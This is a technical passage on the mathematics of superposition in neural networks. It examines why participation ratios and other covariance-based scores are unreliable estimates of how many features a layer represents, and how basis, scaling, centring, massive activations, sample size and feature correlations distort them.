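The curve flattens where superposition is strong, so a small change in the participation ratio produces a large change in the estimated number of features. With 512 neurons and 5,120 random directions, the participation ratio is about 466. Raising it by 5% would make the formula return about 10,800 features, and lowering it by 5% would make it return about 3,200. The estimate depends on the directions being random, and trained codes depart from randomness by enough to shift the ratio by more than 5%.

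### The scale dilemma

In the table above, Σ does depend on the number of features. For any unit-norm tight frame, Σ = σ²(d/m)I, so the coefficient of the identity includes d/m, the number of features per dimension. It therefore seems natural to look at the scale of the matrix rather than its shape.

Two formulas do this. The simpler is tr Σ/σ², which equals ‖W‖_F² for any W and d for unit directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses ‖W‖_F²/m as a baseline in toy models, where W is known, by inverting a "dimensions per feature" measure that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. The other formula is

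‖Σ‖_F² / (σ² tr Σ) = (d + T)/d = 1 + T/d

where the last two expressions again assume unit directions. It equals 1 plus the average squared overlap that a feature has with all the others together. At a tight frame it is exactly d/m, so the codes in the table score 1, 1.5 and 2.5. As a measure of packing this is much better than the participation ratio, although it has blind spots. The unrecoverable code [1, 1] scores 2, the same as [1, −1], and two perpendicular features in a layer of 100 neurons score 1 rather than 0.02, because the unused dimensions don't count.

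Both formulas depend on σ², which cannot be observed. Doubling every feature value and halving the length of every feature direction leaves h unchanged. Requiring unit-length directions removes this freedom but leaves σ² unknown. For example, five features with variance 1 whose directions form a regular pentagon give Σ = 2.5 I. Two perpendicular features with variance 2.5 give the same matrix, even though there are 2.5 features per dimension in the first case and one in the second.

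If we guess σ² from how often a typical feature is active, a tenfold error in that frequency makes the feature count wrong by almost the same factor. In the toy autoencoder, a feature that is active with probability p has a variance of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05 the variance is 0.0160, and the five features of the pentagon give Σ ≈ 0.040 I. At p = 0.005 the variance is 0.00166, and 48 features spaced evenly around the circle give the same Σ ≈ 0.040 I.

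Scores such as the participation ratio don't depend on scale, so they can be computed without knowing σ². For a tight frame, though, the number of features affects only the scale of the covariance matrix, so dividing out the scale removes d/m along with σ². These scores can't recover the number of features for other codes either. A score that doesn't depend on scale or rotation can depend only on the shares of variance along the principal axes, and the construction W = Σ^(1/2)Q can produce any set of shares with any d ≥ m.

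*Superposition as Lossy Compression* encounters a version of this problem and rejects ‖W‖_F²/m for real networks, because W is unknown there and multiplying the weights by a constant changes the result arbitrarily.

### The rank argument

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also gives a different reason to distrust eigenvalues. Its measure of superposition starts from the activations of a sparse autoencoder, where a single feature can split into several dictionary entries that always fire together and inflate the count. The paper reports trying to detect this splitting with an eigenvalue decomposition of the entries' covariance matrix, then abandoning the method on the grounds that the matrix has rank at most m. According to an appendix, the method can therefore never detect more than m features, however large the dictionary.

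The premise is true for the raw activations because Σ is an m by m matrix, so its rank is at most m. It is also true for any linear expansion. If a dictionary turns h into a longer vector z = Vᵀh + c, the covariance matrix of z is VᵀΣV, whose rank cannot exceed that of Σ.

But the autoencoders in that work compute z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and this map is not linear. One neuron is enough to break the argument. Let h be 1 with probability q, −1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. This is the distribution that the code [1, −1] produces from two independent binary features of probability p, with q = p(1 − p). Define z_1 = ReLU(h) and z_2 = ReLU(−h). Each equals 1 with probability q, and they are never 1 together, so both have variance q(1 − q) and their covariance is −q². The determinant of their covariance matrix is

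q²(1 − q)² − q⁴ = q²(1 − 2q)

which is positive whenever q is between 0 and 1/2. The matrix has rank 2, although the layer has only one neuron.

At p = 0.01 the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, 0.0099 and 0.0097, and the participation ratio of z_1 and z_2 is 2.00 to two decimal places. The participation ratio of the neuron itself is 1, as it is for any single neuron. A score computed after the right nonlinear step can therefore count two features in one dimension, so the appendix is wrong about ReLU codes.

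Even without this limit, rank does not measure the number of features. Suppose a neuron carries one feature, uniform between 0 and 1, and ten ReLUs with different thresholds between 0 and 1 take it as input. No output is a linear combination of the others plus a constant, so their covariance matrix has rank 10, even though there is only one neuron and one feature. The participation ratio would mislead much less than the rank here, because the ten outputs rise together and most of their variance lies along a single direction. A nonlinear code can contain information that Σ lacks, but it also contains structure introduced by the nonlinearity and its thresholds.

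The rank limit applies to scores computed from raw activations, but it is a weaker objection than non-identifiability. The rank limit alone would still allow a score that stays below m and increases steadily with d. The construction of W from Σ shows that no score based on Σ has to increase with d.

### What the spectrum of WWᵀ shows when W is known

The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are far more informative when the feature directions are known. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. Three of them, for rock, paper and scissors, form a triangle in a plane. The other two, for heads and tails, point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. WWᵀ has the eigenvalue 3/2 throughout the plane and 2 along the axis, which equals the number of features per dimension in each group. The participation ratio of the whole arrangement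 is 25/8.5, or about 2.94, which combines the two groups into a single number.

Ivanov and colleagues prove when the eigenvalues can be read this way. Their condition uses the feature dimensionality from Elhage and colleagues,

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / (sum over all j of (w_i·w_j)²)

where the sum includes j = i. D_i is 1 if w_i is perpendicular to every other direction and smaller if it overlaps with some. It is 1/2 for each of two opposite directions, 2/3 in the triangle and 2/5 in the pentagon. The D_i of all features can never add up to more than m. If they add up to exactly m, every feature direction lies inside a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, meaning a set of directions that share one eigenvalue. The features within each eigenspace then form a tight frame of their own.

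The proof compares D_i with the feature's leverage, ℓ_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺w_i, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The leverages add up to the rank of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D_i ≤ ℓ_i for each feature, with equality only if w_i lies in a single eigenspace. If the D_i add up to m, every D_i must equal ℓ_i, so every w_i lies in a single eigenspace. Then D_i = |w_i|²/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of that eigenspace. If the w_i are also unit vectors, each eigenvalue is the number of features per dimension in its group.

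To test whether the D_i sum to m after training, Ivanov and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, varying the number of dimensions from 16 to 512 and the sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The sum was approximately m across the sweep, but fell slightly short when the features were very sparse.

This bears directly on covariance scores. For unit directions, rearranging PR = d²/(d + T) shows that the participation ratio equals d times the harmonic mean of the D_i. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so

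PR ≤ D_1 + D_2 + … + D_d ≤ m

The participation ratio is a lower bound on how much of the space the features occupy. In the experiments, that amount stayed close to m while the number of input features per dimension ranged from 2 to 64, so a nearly full space is weak evidence of how many features share it.

Even when the spectrum is known, it usually does not determine how the directions are arranged. One exception is a tight frame of d directions in d − 1 dimensions, which must be a simplex, the generalization of the triangle and the tetrahedron. But the eight corners of a cube and those of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) can both form tight frames in three dimensions, with WWᵀ = (8/3)I. The two shapes then have the same eigenvalues, although training produces the antiprism.

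Someone who has Σ but not W can infer even less. In the game example, σ² is unknown, so only the 4 : 3 ratio between the eigenvalues can be recovered. By the equal-length construction, ten unit directions with eigenvalues 4, 3 and 3 would fit just as well, although those directions need not lie within the eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they verified the saturation condition only in toy models and that nobody has directly measured whether each feature in a real network lies in a single eigenspace.

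### Total overlap in trained codes

Borobia and colleagues checked how close trained codes come to the least possible overlap. They took 24 decoder matrices from released sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from a hybrid language model, rescaled every column to unit length and treated the columns as feature directions. For comparison, they generated random codes of the same shapes.

Their ratio differs from T divided by its minimum because they don't have to read feature i with w_i. They allow any vector g with g·w_i = 1 and choose the one that picks up the least from the other features. The smallest possible sum of squared interference for feature i is then 1/ℓ_i − 1, where ℓ_i is the same leverage as before. Adding this over all features and dividing by d(d − m)/m gives the ratio, which is at least 1 and equals 1 exactly when every feature has leverage m/d.

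The 40 trained matrices scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, all higher than their random counterparts, which scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A score near the minimum is therefore not evidence of a clever arrangement, since random directions score even closer to it.

These ratios also limit the participation ratio of WWᵀ. The allowed choices include reading each feature with its own unit direction, so the plain overlap T must exceed its minimum by at least the factor that Borobia and colleagues report. Their highest factor, 1.2018, comes from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, where the dictionary has 16 directions per dimension. T is then at least 1.2018 × d(d − m)/m, so the participation ratio is at most 0.84m, compared with 0.94m for random directions. Applying the formula that assumes random directions to 0.84m would give an estimate of 5.3 features per dimension instead of 16.

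The deviation seems to come from what the model has learned rather than from fitting a dictionary. The research group EleutherAI released two sets of autoencoders with the same training recipe, one for the trained small language model SmolLM2-135M and one for a copy with random weights. The ratio was lower for the random copy in all ten layers, at 1.0038 to 1.0065. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models. Dictionaries can also contain dead entries, which never activate but still affect the geometry, and Borobia and colleagues could not remove them without activation data.

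The training loss can matter far more. In 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained, the usual squared error gave ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, while a fourth-power loss gave a ratio of 1.0002.

The number of features, however, had almost no effect on this measure of overlap, even with every direction known. In three dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia-160m, another small language model, the number of directions per dimension rose sixteenfold, from 5.3 to 42.7 to 85.3, while the ratio went from 1.067 to 1.075 to 1.073.

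## Sensitivity to basis, scale, centring and sample size

Computing one of these scores requires choosing a basis, whether to rescale the neurons and subtract the mean, and how many tokens to collect. These choices don't change how many features the network represents, so a score that tracks feature packing should not depend on them.

### Rotation

Rotating the activations replaces h with Uh, where UUᵀ = I, and replaces Σ with UΣUᵀ. This preserves the eigenvalues of Σ, and therefore its participation ratio, effective rank and trace-to-norm ratios. The same measures can change when computed from the correlation matrix R, because R is normalised by the standard deviations of individual neurons, which change under rotation.

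The earlier pair of uncorrelated neurons has variances 9 and 1, so Σ = diag(9, 1), PR(R) = 2 and PR(Σ) = 1.22. After a 45° rotation, both neurons have variance 5 and their covariance is 4 or −4, depending on the direction of rotation. The squared correlation is then 0.64, so PR(R) drops to 2/1.64, or 1.22, while PR(Σ) stays at 1.22.

If each original neuron carried one feature, the rotation makes the neurons polysemantic and gives them a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 without creating any superposition. If the two features had equal variances, the rotated neurons would be just as polysemantic but uncorrelated at every angle. So the mean squared correlation does not measure polysemanticity either.

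Any layer whose Σ has full rank allows the same manipulation. Rotating the neuron basis onto the principal axes makes every correlation zero, so PR(R) = m. A different rotation, built from the pairwise rotations that made feature directions equally long in the proof above, gives all the neurons the same variance. R is then a multiple of Σ, so PR(R) = PR(Σ). Rotating gradually from one basis to the other takes PR(R) through every value in between.

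How much the choice of basis matters depends on where in the network the activations come from. The MLP layer of a transformer block applies an activation function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are part of the computation. Correlations between those neurons are a real property of the layer, even if they are weak evidence about packing. The residual stream has no activation function that fixes its axes. In a model that normalizes vectors only by their length, one can merge the normalization layers' learned gains into the neighbouring weights, then rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, without changing the outputs. Two models that behave identically can therefore have very different values of PR(R).

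Trained residual streams nevertheless have special axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalization and floating-point rounding as causes, and tentatively attributed the axes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each parameter's update by that parameter's own gradient history. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter language model. The model develops channels with unusually large activations when trained with Adam, but has no privileged basis when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

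Adam treats reordered or sign-flipped axes exactly like the originals, but not rotated ones. In one test in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a general rotation changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size. So a correlation score for the residual stream depends partly on the optimizer.

### Scale and normalization

Multiplying all activations by the same constant does not change tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F or the participation ratio, but it does change the similar-looking tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F². For Σ = diag(9, 1), tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F² is 10/82, or about 0.122, and multiplying the activations by 10 reduces it to about 0.00122.

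This variant is the reciprocal of the earlier formula ‖Σ‖_F² / (σ² tr Σ), multiplied by 1/σ², so it too depends on the unknown variance of the features. With σ² = 1, the pentagon scores 0.4, the correct number of dimensions per feature. In the toy autoencoder, lowering the probability that a feature is active from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the pentagon's score from 25 to 241, even though the feature directions stay the same.

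Rescaling individual neurons changes Σ but not R, which is the opposite of rotation's effect. Dividing the first neuron of diag(9, 1) by 3 raises PR(Σ) from 1.22 to 2. In a ReLU layer, this change also need not affect the network's behavior, because multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the layer's contribution unchanged. Scores based on Σ are therefore arbitrary in a ReLU layer, just as scores based on R are arbitrary in the residual stream.

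A score that is unchanged by rotation, reflection and the rescaling of single neurons can depend only on the rank of Σ. Every invertible matrix is a product of a rotation or reflection, a separate rescaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection, so such a score would be unchanged by every invertible linear map. For any full-rank Σ, one of these maps turns Σ into the identity. This map raises the participation ratio to m but loses no information, since a decoder can begin by inverting it.

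Normalization layers combine several of these changes. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, divides each activation vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each neuron by a learned gain. The gains rescale each neuron separately, so they affect only Σ scores. The divisor varies from token to token, so the division can affect both kinds of score.

PR(Σ) and neuron correlations measured before a normalization layer are not comparable with those measured after it. Suppose half the tokens lie at ±10 along one axis and half at ±1 along a perpendicular axis, with both signs equally common. The variances are 50 and 0.5, and PR(Σ) is 1.02. Dividing each vector by its root mean square makes the variances equal and raises PR(Σ) to 2. If the two axes lie at 45° to the neurons, the correlation between the neurons also falls from 0.98 to 0.

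### Centring

Without subtracting the mean μ, one gets the second-moment matrix instead of the covariance matrix:

E[hhᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ

The extra term adds variance-like weight along a single direction. Suppose Σ = I in 100 dimensions and μ has squared length 100, which is what one gets if every neuron's mean equals its standard deviation. The matrix has one eigenvalue of 101 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, so

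PR = 200² / (101² + 99) = 40,000 / 10,300 ≈ 3.9

The centred value is 100. Effective rank falls less, to 19.4, because it gives more weight to the 99 small eigenvalues. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue falls to 1.98.

Without centring, the correlation between two neurons becomes the cosine similarity between their lists of activations. If all neurons have the same positive mean and a standard deviation equal to that mean, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5 even when every correlation is zero.

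"Centred" can also mean two things. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes subtracting each neuron's mean over inputs, which gives the covariance matrix used here, from subtracting each input's mean over neurons. The two generally lead to different participation ratios. LayerNorm subtracts each input's mean over neurons, which removes μ only if μ is the same for every neuron.

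### Massive activations

Language models produce offsets far larger than the one in that example. Massive activations are entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as occurring in a few coordinates at a single token position and barely changing between inputs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary outlier dimensions, in which a whole channel tends to be large.

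Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of the models met an existing criterion, which requires an entry to be greater than 100 and also greater than 1,000 times the median entry for the same token. The largest entry was 696,320, in Gemma 3 27B, at a token whose median was 31.2. In a representative layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the largest was 167. In Ling-mini, the largest entry rose from 7,648 at the 5-trillion-token checkpoint to 10,240 at the 20-trillion-token checkpoint.

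Suppose, for example, that a layer has 4,096 neurons whose activations at ordinary tokens are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that every text has 1,024 tokens. At the first token, the activation vector is always the same, with 1,000 in one entry and zeros elsewhere. A fixed vector is a fair approximation because *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, in Qwen3-4B, the activation vector at such a token keeps nearly the same direction across inputs.

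Subtracting the mean barely helps here, because the mean of that neuron over all tokens is only 0.98. Its variance is still about 977, which lowers PR(Σ) from 4,096 to 27. If the entry were 10,000, PR(Σ) would be 1.09. Leaving out the first token of each text returns PR(Σ) to 4,096 in both cases.

The outlier does not affect the correlation matrix in this example, since the neurons are still uncorrelated and PR(R) stays at 4,096. But this depends on the outlier lying along a neuron axis. If the layer is rotated so that the outlier spreads evenly over all 4,096 neurons, PR(R) falls to 27 as well. Chen and colleagues list three methods, QuaRot, SpinQuant and DuQuant, that use such rotations to remove outlier coordinates before storing activations at low precision.

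*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for uncentred activations. Let the first token's squared length be c times the other tokens' total squared length, and let α be the share of the other tokens' total that lies along the first token's direction. The largest eigenvalue is at least the sum of squared projections onto any one direction. Applying this to the first token's direction shows that the largest eigenvalue is at least (c + α)/(c + 1) of the sum of all eigenvalues. The participation ratio can't exceed one over the square of that share, so at c = 10 it is at most 1.21, whatever the other tokens' activations are.

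They also tested the mechanism in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first MLP's contribution to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. The entropy of the spectrum stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. They give these values in bits but label the plots "normalized entropy", so converting them to effective ranks would be risky, though the direction of the effect is clear. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's activation vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy.

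A participation ratio near 1 is weak evidence about how many features a layer represents. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a single principal component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which limits the participation ratio to 1/0.9², or 1.23. Yet halfway through GPT-2 XL, linear classifiers identify a word's inflection with 97% accuracy and its dictionary form with 74% accuracy. The layer represents much more than one feature, mostly in directions with too little variance to noticeably affect the participation ratio.

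The choice of tokens probably explains why the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 components out of 4,096, even though Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured a collapse in its predecessor. Their measurements include the beginning-of-sequence token, whereas *Model Internal Sleuthing* uses only tokens that belong to words. Llama's tokenizer puts a separate start token in front of the text, and that token has the massive activation. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally have no separate start token, so the first word has it instead. If this explanation is right, leaving out one token per text can raise the score from nearly 1 to hundreds or more.

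### Sample size

Even with the right tokens, a finite sample biases the participation ratio downward. Let x_1, …, x_n be n independent activation vectors whose true mean is zero, and let Σ̂ be the covariance matrix estimated from them. Its squared Frobenius norm is an average over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself:

‖Σ̂‖_F² = (1/n²) × (sum over i and j of (x_i·x_j)²)

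Two different samples contribute tr(Σ²) on average, which is the correct value. A sample paired with itself contributes |x_i|⁴, which is usually much larger. For Gaussian data, working out the averages gives

1/PR(Σ̂) ≈ 1/PR(Σ) + 1/n

If all m directions have the same variance, PR(Σ) = m, but the estimate from n samples is about mn/(m + n). A thousand samples in a thousand dimensions therefore give about 500 instead of 1000. For the same data, random matrix theory predicts an effective rank of about 607 and a trace divided by the largest eigenvalue of about 250. Limited sampling also affects the correlation matrix. With n samples, independent Gaussian neurons have a mean squared sample correlation of about 1/n, even though their true correlations are zero.

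The bias is small when n is much larger than the true participation ratio, regardless of the number of neurons. With a true value of 50, a thousand samples give an estimate of 47.6. A flat spectrum in 4,096 dimensions needs about 78,000 independent samples for the estimate to come within 5%. The required sample size grows if activation vectors vary a lot in length, because the bias term 1/n becomes E|x|⁴ / (n (E|x|²)²). If nine tokens in ten had activations near zero and the rest had equal lengths, this term would be ten times as large.

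The earlier formula for counting random directions magnifies this bias. For 5,120 features in 512 dimensions, estimating the participation ratio from ten thousand Gaussian samples would lower it from about 466 to 445, and the formula would then give about 3,400 features.

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the self-pairs. With a known mean of zero, the corrected estimate is

(average over i ≠ j of |x_i|² |x_j|²) / (average over i ≠ j of (x_i·x_j)²)

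When the mean is also estimated from the data, subtracting it mixes every sample into every term. Expanding the products and averaging each term over sets of up to four different samples removes the resulting bias from the numerator and denominator, although their ratio keeps a small bias.

They offer a second correction for experiments that record only some of the neurons in a larger population. For a network layer in which every neuron is visible, the version that corrects only for sampled inputs is the right choice. The second correction would instead estimate the dimension of an imagined infinite population. For independent neurons that dimension has no upper limit, whereas the layer's own participation ratio can't exceed m.

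Their first test used synthetic data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. The corrected estimator stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of input and neuron counts, with a slight bias for very small samples. Their approximation for the uncorrected score, 1/PR ≈ 1/(inputs) + 1/(neurons) + 1/(true dimension), gives 28.6 for 200 inputs and 100 neurons, before accounting for noise. They also subsampled four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans. The true dimension of these recordings is unknown, but the fully corrected estimate changed least as the sample shrank.

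The language model test used the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages, passed through Llama 3, which has 4,096 neurons per layer. Correcting for the number of sentences made the estimate stable, but correcting for the number of neurons made almost no difference. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected score badly underestimated the dimension, because 48 centred vectors span at most 47 dimensions. It still preserved the broad rise and fall from layer to layer, so a biased score can still be good enough for comparing layers of the same width on the same inputs.

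All of this assumes independent samples, but tokens from one document share a topic, a language and often whole phrases. As an extreme case, suppose 1,000 documents each contribute 100 identical vectors to a layer with 1,000 equally varied dimensions. There are 100,000 tokens, but the uncorrected score is still about 500. Leaving out the self-pairs raises it only to 502, because pairs of tokens from the same document lower the score in the same way. Averaging only over pairs of tokens from different documents would fix this. Taking one token per document, as the Llama test did with sentences, also works but discards most of the data.

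The table lists the effects of each choice. The fifth column uses the example with Σ = I in 100 dimensions and the mean spread evenly over the neurons. The last column uses 1,000 independent Gaussian samples in 1,000 dimensions with equal variance, without correction.

| Score | Rotation | Same rescaling for all neurons | Separate rescaling of neurons | Mean left in | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
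| PR(Σ) | unchanged | unchanged | changes | 100 → 3.9 | 1,000 → 500 |
| tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F | unchanged | unchanged | changes | 10 → 1.97 | 31.6 → 22.4 |
| Effective rank of Σ | unchanged | unchanged | changes | 100 → 19.4 | 1,000 → 607 |
| tr Σ / λ_max | unchanged | unchanged | changes | 100 → 1.98 | 1,000 → 250 |
| tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F² | unchanged | changes | changes | 1 → 0.019 | 1 → 0.5 |
| PR(R) | changes | unchanged | unchanged | 100 → 3.9 | 1,000 → 500 |
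| Mean squared correlation | changes | unchanged | unchanged | 0 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.001 |

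## How correlated, rare and unequal features change the scores

Even a perfectly measured covariance matrix depends on the dataset as well as the network. In Σ = W Σ_f Wᵀ, W comes from the network and Σ_f contains the variances and covariances of the features in the data. Most examples so far assumed uncorrelated features with equal variance, which makes Σ_f a multiple of the identity, so only W affects the shape of Σ. In real text, some features are far more common than others, and many occur together.

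### Four codes in a plane

The table compares four codes with two neurons, unit-length feature directions and features of equal variance σ². The perpendicular directions lie along the neuron axes.

| Code | Eigenvalues of Σ/σ² | PR | Effective rank | Mean squared correlation | Recoverable features per dimension | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions, independent features | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
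| Regular pentagon, independent rare features | 2.5, 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | yes |
| Perpendicular directions, features correlated at 0.8 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 0.64 | 1 | no |
| Directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, independent features | 2, 1 | 1.8 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 1.5 | yes |

For the correlated pair, Σ/σ² has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so the participation ratio is 2²/(1.8² + 0.2²) = 4/3.28, or about 1.22, even though each neuron still carries exactly one feature.

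For the directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, WWᵀ has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, which gives 3²/(2² + 1²) = 1.8. If the features are on/off and there is no noise, a nonlinear decoder can recover all three exactly, however often they occur. The first neuron's activation, f_1 + 0.71 f_2, takes a different value for each of the four combinations of f_1 and f_2, so it determines both. Subtracting 0.71 f_2 from the second neuron's activation then leaves f_3.

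The codes with superposition have participation ratios of 2 and 1.8, and the codes without it have ratios of 2 and 1.22, so no cutoff separates the two groups. Treating a low ratio as a sign of superposition would pick out the correlated pair, which has none. Treating a high ratio as the sign would rank the plain perpendicular pair above a code that holds 1.5 features per dimension.

Weak correlations between many features lower the score as much as weak correlations between many neurons. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of neurons in rats, shows that if every pair has correlation ρ, the participation ratio stays below 1/ρ². For example, 4,096 features on perpendicular directions in 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 98 if each pair has a correlation of 0.1.

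If features are correlated only within Q groups of equal size, the limit on the participation ratio is Q/ρ². Suppose the 4,096 features belong to 64 topics with 64 features each, and features on the same topic have a correlation of 0.5. The participation ratio is then about 245, just under the limit of 256. The ratio depends much more on the number of topics than on the number of features.

### Feature correlation and direction overlap are interchangeable

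Correlation between features and overlap between their directions affect the spectrum in the same way. W Σ_f Wᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ_f G, where G = WᵀW is the Gram matrix. Σ_f G is the transpose of G Σ_f, so they have the same eigenvalues. Swapping G and Σ_f therefore leaves every eigenvalue-based score unchanged. For example, two perpendicular features with a correlation of 0.8 have the same spectrum as two independent features whose directions have a dot product of 0.8 (about 37° apart).

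When both effects are present, they can reinforce each other or cancel. For two unit directions with dot product g, carrying features with correlation c, the eigenvalues of Σ/σ² are

(1 + g)(1 + c) and (1 − g)(1 − c)

When two features have a correlation of c = 0.8, perpendicular directions give a participation ratio of 1.22. An overlap of g = 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.07, and an overlap of g = −0.5 raises it to 1.6, although the squared overlap is the same. At g = −0.8, the effects of correlation and overlap cancel exactly, and the ratio is 2. The layer has two dimensions and two recoverable features in all four cases.

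The score can also change while the weights stay the same. Consider again the directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, with on/off features that are each active a third of the time. If the features are independent, the participation ratio is 1.8. If f_1 and f_3 never occur together, their correlation is −0.5. This cancels the covariance that f_2 creates between the neurons and raises the participation ratio to 2. The decoder still recovers all three features exactly.

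The rat study found a change of this kind in real neurons. In groups of three to nine neurons in the taste cortex, the participation ratio averaged 2.6 between trials and 2.0 after the animal received a taste. The ratio was still lower after a taste when the researchers matched the number and length of the trials.

### Rare features contribute little variance

An on/off feature that is active with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions, and one is active 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so

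PR(Σ) = 0.2599² / (0.25² + 0.0099²) ≈ 1.08

The layer still represents one feature per dimension. If each feature has its own neuron, PR(R) is still 2, but a 45° rotation lowers it to 1.08 as well.

Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow a power law, so this inequality is severe in practice. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 independent on/off features with perpendicular directions, and the k-th most common feature is active with probability 0.5/k. The participation ratio is only about 62, even though a linear decoder recovers every feature perfectly.

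Rare features are also the easiest for a network to store in superposition, since they seldom interfere with each other. Suppose a two-neuron layer has a participation ratio of 2 and two perpendicular on/off features, each active half the time. It then gains 100 independent features, each active once in 10,000 inputs, along 100 different directions chosen so that no two rare features give the same activation vector on any background. A precise enough nonlinear decoder can err only when two rare features are active together, so each rare feature has a recovery score of about 0.99. The layer goes from 1 to 51 recoverable features per dimension. But the new features add only about 0.01 to a total variance of 0.5, so the participation ratio stays above 1.999 whatever their directions.

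Firing rates also affect which code a network learns. Elhage and colleagues took the toy autoencoder that learns a pentagon and changed how often one of the five features was active. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Below a certain rate, the network dropped the feature and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposite directions. With equal variances, this arrangement and the original pentagon both have a participation ratio of 2, although the number of features per dimension has fallen from 2.5 to 2.

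### How training arranges correlated features

Correlations affect the learned directions too. In the toy autoencoder, Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to get perpendicular directions if there is room. With less room they lie close together, and with too little they merge into a single direction that represents their principal component. Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposite directions. Placing correlated features close together and anticorrelated features opposite each other gives g and c the same sign in the formula above, which lowers the participation ratio.

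However, symmetry can hide the effect of correlation. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs whose members were always active together. When activity was sparse, the network arranged the features in a hexagon with each pair side by side. As activity became denser, each pair gradually merged into one direction. If the pairs stay 120° apart with equal variances, Σ remains a multiple of the identity, so the participation ratio is 2 whether there are six separate directions or three merged ones.

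Prieto and colleagues studied correlated features in real text, using words as the known features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appears and a 0 for each that doesn't. They trained the toy autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these inputs. Each column of W is the direction of one word.

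Their main finding is that interference can help reconstruction. The simplest case is two features in one dimension that always have the same value, with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. The dot product of the hidden activation with w_1 is f_1/2 + f_2/2. The f_2/2 term is interference, but since f_2 = f_1, the sum is exactly f_1.

An autoencoder without a ReLU makes the best use of such correlations by keeping the top m principal components of its input. WᵀW is then the projection onto those components, and the interference in the reading for feature i is

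(1 − |w_i|²) f_i − ε_i

where f_i is measured from its mean and ε_i is the part of the feature that the m components miss. If the data vary in at most m independent directions, ε_i is zero and the interference is proportional to the feature itself.

For a covariance score, this solution has an awkward consequence. The activations have the covariance eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m of the top principal components of the input, so

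PR(Σ) = (λ_1 + … + λ_m)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_m²)

Every number in this formula comes from the Wikipedia text. The feature directions satisfy WWᵀ = I, so the participation ratio would be m if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Any shortfall from m is therefore due to word frequencies and word correlations in the text.

With a ReLU, the network can also filter out interference. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations follow a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned roughly the same circular arrangement as the linear network. With six to ten dimensions, it represented features as pairs of opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

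The choice between these strategies depends partly on weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights. Filtering with a ReLU requires directions of about unit length, so ‖W‖_F² is about d when the network represents all d features. The projection requires only ‖W‖_F² = m, so weight decay favors it when m is much smaller than d. In the Wikipedia networks, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at m = 200. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. A training setting can therefore change the geometry, and so the covariance score, even when the data are the same.

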